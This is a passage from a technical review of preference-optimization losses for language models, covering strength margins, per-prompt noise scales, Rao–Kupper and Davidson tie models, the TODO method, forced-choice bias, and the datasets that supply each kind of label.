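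When a pair's scores are equal, the scaled loss is 0 and the pair has no effect on training, but the margin loss becomes ordinary DPO and trains on whichever response is listed as the winner. The margin loss performed better despite training on these arbitrary labels.

Comparing preferences was clearly better than using score gaps in the smaller experiment, but in the larger one the difference of 1.1 points was within the margin of error. The method also differs in more than its margins, because random pairing makes strong preferences appear more often as the pair being trained, much as the scaled loss does.

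A second version, which trained on every preference equally often, predicted UltraFeedback's preferences much better (80.0 percent) but wrote worse responses. Its accuracy didn't fall when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the comparisons with random ones, so the gain probably came from how they sampled the pairs. No people compared preferences in these experiments, so it is unknown how reliably people can do it.

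### Margins adjusted for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues tested strength margins with human ratings from HelpSteer3-Preference. They also added a scale q for each prompt, to allow for prompts where preferences are noisier:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\tau k}{q}\right)$$

The constant τ sets the size of the margins. A small network uses features of the prompt to predict q, which lies between 0.5 and 2. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive. When τ is 1 and a "slightly better" pair has equal scores, the loss pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.73 if q is 1 and 0.31 if q is 2.

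A reward model from the Skywork family compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 prompts, where the 95 percent intervals extend about 3.5 points in each direction:

| Method | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margin | 54.8% |
| Strength margin and prompt scale | 55.8% |
| Strength margin and length normalization | 56.6% |
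| All three | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 58.9% |

Length normalization divides each response's change in log probability by its number of tokens, so that long responses don't get larger margins just for being long. SimPO, a DPO variant that also normalizes for length, doesn't use strength ratings but had a higher win rate than the strength margin alone. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the strength margin did no better than ordinary DPO (50.6 percent).

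The best result therefore depends on combining all three changes. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the intervals cover the choice of prompts but not the variation between runs. The full method also needs five extra models to estimate q, and q doesn't measure disagreement among raters. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the noise for a prompt can't be determined from one pair, which is usually all their data has for each prompt, and they warn that q may also reflect errors in the extra models.

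### Two models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for a tie, even between identical responses. Two extensions from statistics add one. Let $\lambda_1 = e^{r_1}$ and $\lambda_2 = e^{r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 gives

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\nu\lambda_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1+\nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\nu\lambda_1)}$$

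and Davidson's model of 1970 gives

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}$$

In both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, ν controls how common ties are. Rao and Kupper imagined a rater who can't perceive small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha = \log \nu$. Their model is the same as ordinal regression with three labels (first, tie and second). Davidson wanted the odds between the two responses to stay at $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ among raters who do choose.

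Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The two models then diverge as the score difference grows:

| Score difference | Rao–Kupper: first / tie / second | Davidson: first / tie / second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
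| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

Davidson's model thus predicts many more ties between clearly unequal responses. Developers with enough tied votes could check which model fits their raters better and estimate ν instead of assuming it.

### What forced choice does to learned strength

If raters would like to declare a tie but must pick a side, a Bradley–Terry model learns score differences that are too small. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove this for the Rao–Kupper model, on the assumption that undecided raters pick either side with equal probability. The chance of choosing the first response is then its chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie. If the true difference is Δ, the learned difference is

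$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}$$

When ν is 3 and Δ is 2, raters choose the first response 83 percent of the time (71 percent plus half of 25), which corresponds to a learned difference of 1.61. The same reasoning applies to Davidson's model, and the result can be compared with dropping tied votes altogether:

| Treatment of ties | Learned difference, Rao–Kupper | Learned difference, Davidson |
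|---|---|---|
| Raters must choose | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Developers drop tied votes | 2.80 | 2.00 |

With these parameters, forced choice halves every difference under Davidson's model. For DPO or RLHF, that has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer could compensate by adjusting β alone. Under the Rao–Kupper model, forced choice shrinks differences less evenly. It reduces a difference of 0.2 by 25 percent and a difference of 2 by 19 percent, and it never reduces a difference by more than 0.51.

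Liu and colleagues treat the shrinkage as a bias, and a difference of 1.61 is indeed too small as an estimate of the hidden scores that the tie model assumes. But it gives the right estimate of p for raters who must choose. The assumption that undecided raters pick at random may also fail, since they may favor the response they read last or follow an instruction to prefer the shorter one.

Liu and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting the margin inside the loss. With the best setting, a ν of 5, a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 53.3 to 60.4 percent. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with this loss beat ordinary DPO in 54 to 56 percent of decided comparisons, depending on the judge.

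It isn't clear that removing the bias caused these gains. As described, the algorithm subtracts the bias, which is negative for a preferred response, from the model's margin before calculating the loss. In the example above, training would end with a difference of about 1.28, further from the true value of 2 than the 1.61 reached without the correction. The gains may have another cause, or the code may differ from the description.

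Liu and colleagues also had two AI models label ties in HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5 percent), and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2 percent). In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of the same dataset, people could answer "none" and did so in 20 percent of judgments, so these AI labels are probably a poor substitute for human ones.

Training with a tie-aware loss outperformed ordinary DPO. Its advantage grew with the share of tied pairs and remained when every pair was a tie. The all-ties result provides little evidence about learning from ties. DPO normally starts with all margins at 0, where the tie loss is already at its minimum, so training only on ties wouldn't change the model. The result would show only that training on the original labels of tied pairs harmed the model.

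### Adding ties to DPO

A tie-aware version of DPO uses the loss −log P(first) for a pair with a winner and −log P(tie) for a tied pair. The table shows the weight with which each pair increases the margin, using Chen and colleagues' values of ν. A negative weight moves the margin back towards 0.

| Method | Win, margin 0 | Win, margin 2 | Tie, margin 0 | Tie, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, tie recorded as a win | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
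| DPO, tie with balanced labels | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Davidson | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.23 |

For ties, these losses have much the same effect as tie training, which uses the ordinary loss with balanced labels. They differ more on wins, where they keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores for longer. For a win, the Rao–Kupper loss is the margin loss with the same margin, α, for every pair.

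Chen and colleagues had no human-labelled ties, so they built tied pairs from automatic scores. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English. For summaries, they trained a DPO model on Summarize from Feedback and, for each prompt, counted the pair with the smallest margin as tied.

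Adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse when the slightly higher-scoring response in each tied pair was treated as the winner. The ties also kept the model closer to the reference model. When the ties were included using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss instead, the model performed about as well as with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

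In the 2024 experiments, ties made training more conservative but did not raise the best performance. The 2025 conference paper by Chen and colleagues also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

The effect on confidence was much larger. These are the margins on held-out pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, with a β of 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Tied pairs, mean ± standard deviation |
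|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The model trained only on clear pairs predicted a preference with near certainty for most tied pairs. A margin of 13 corresponds to a probability of 0.999998. Removing close pairs from a dataset can therefore produce a model that gives large margins even when two responses are equally good, so its margins may be unreliable as a measure of confidence.

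### TODO and the effect of a constant margin

Guo and colleagues developed TODO, a method that uses the Rao–Kupper model with an α of 0.5. At that setting, the model gives two equally good responses only a 24 percent chance of a tie. They trained two models on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and varied the share of ties, counting a pair as tied when GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

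| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight cases, but ties don't explain most of its advantage with Mistral. With Mistral, TODO did best when the data had no ties, and its lead shrank as ties replaced clear pairs. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant margin of 0.5, so the margin must have produced the gain. For Llama 3, a 20 percent share of ties helped, although the differences are small for a benchmark graded by an AI judge.

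The best evidence for learning from ties comes from human votes. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Chatbot Arena conversations, first without ties and then with 17 percent ties. Adding ties raised TODO's accuracy on held-out preferences from 76.8 to 78.5 percent and lowered DPO's from 77.5 to 76.3 percent. On UltraFeedback, adding 20 percent ties lowered both methods' accuracy. A tie declared by a person may be better evidence that two responses are equally good than equal scores from GPT-4, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. Some of the arena ties may also have been "both are bad" votes.

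### What data each loss needs

Few public datasets can supply every kind of label:

| Loss | Needs for each pair | Public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Margin or scaled | A winner and a strength | HelpSteer2-Preference, HelpSteer3-Preference, MultiPref; score gaps in UltraFeedback |
| Regression | A rating for each response | HelpSteer2 (people), UltraFeedback (GPT-4) |
| Ordinal | A strength label, including zero if available | HelpSteer2-Preference, HelpSteer3-Preference, MultiPref |
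| Margin from comparing preferences | A judgment of which of two preferences is stronger | No human labels in these sources; comparisons can be derived from strengths or score gaps |
| Rao–Kupper, Davidson or TODO | A winner or a declared tie | MultiPref, Chatbot Arena conversations |

HH-RLHF's public files don't fully support any of these losses, because they record only which response won. A developer can still apply a constant margin or Liu and colleagues' correction, but has to guess how large to make it. Summarize from Feedback includes confidence ratings for some comparisons, which could serve as weights if the developer accepts confidence as a proxy for preference strength.

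MultiPref suits the ordinal loss especially well because its raters could choose a tie, a slight preference or a clear one, so the middle category records ties that raters chose. Afsharrad and colleagues instead used the HelpSteer datasets, where zeros come only from averaging split votes. For these pairs, a tie-aware loss would pull the two responses' scores together even though every annotator had a preference.

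Training on individual ratings avoids this, and HelpSteer3-Preference includes up to three per pair. Each rating then enters the loss unchanged, and the ordinal loss needs only one threshold between −1 and +1. But the ordinal model still fits firm disagreement poorly. With the thresholds in the earlier example and equal scores, "much better" has a probability of only 2 percent in each direction, so one annotator giving −3 and another +3 would be extremely rare under the model. A larger noise scale for divisive prompts, like Khorasani and colleagues' q, could make such ratings more probable, but estimating it reliably would take several ratings and response pairs for each prompt.
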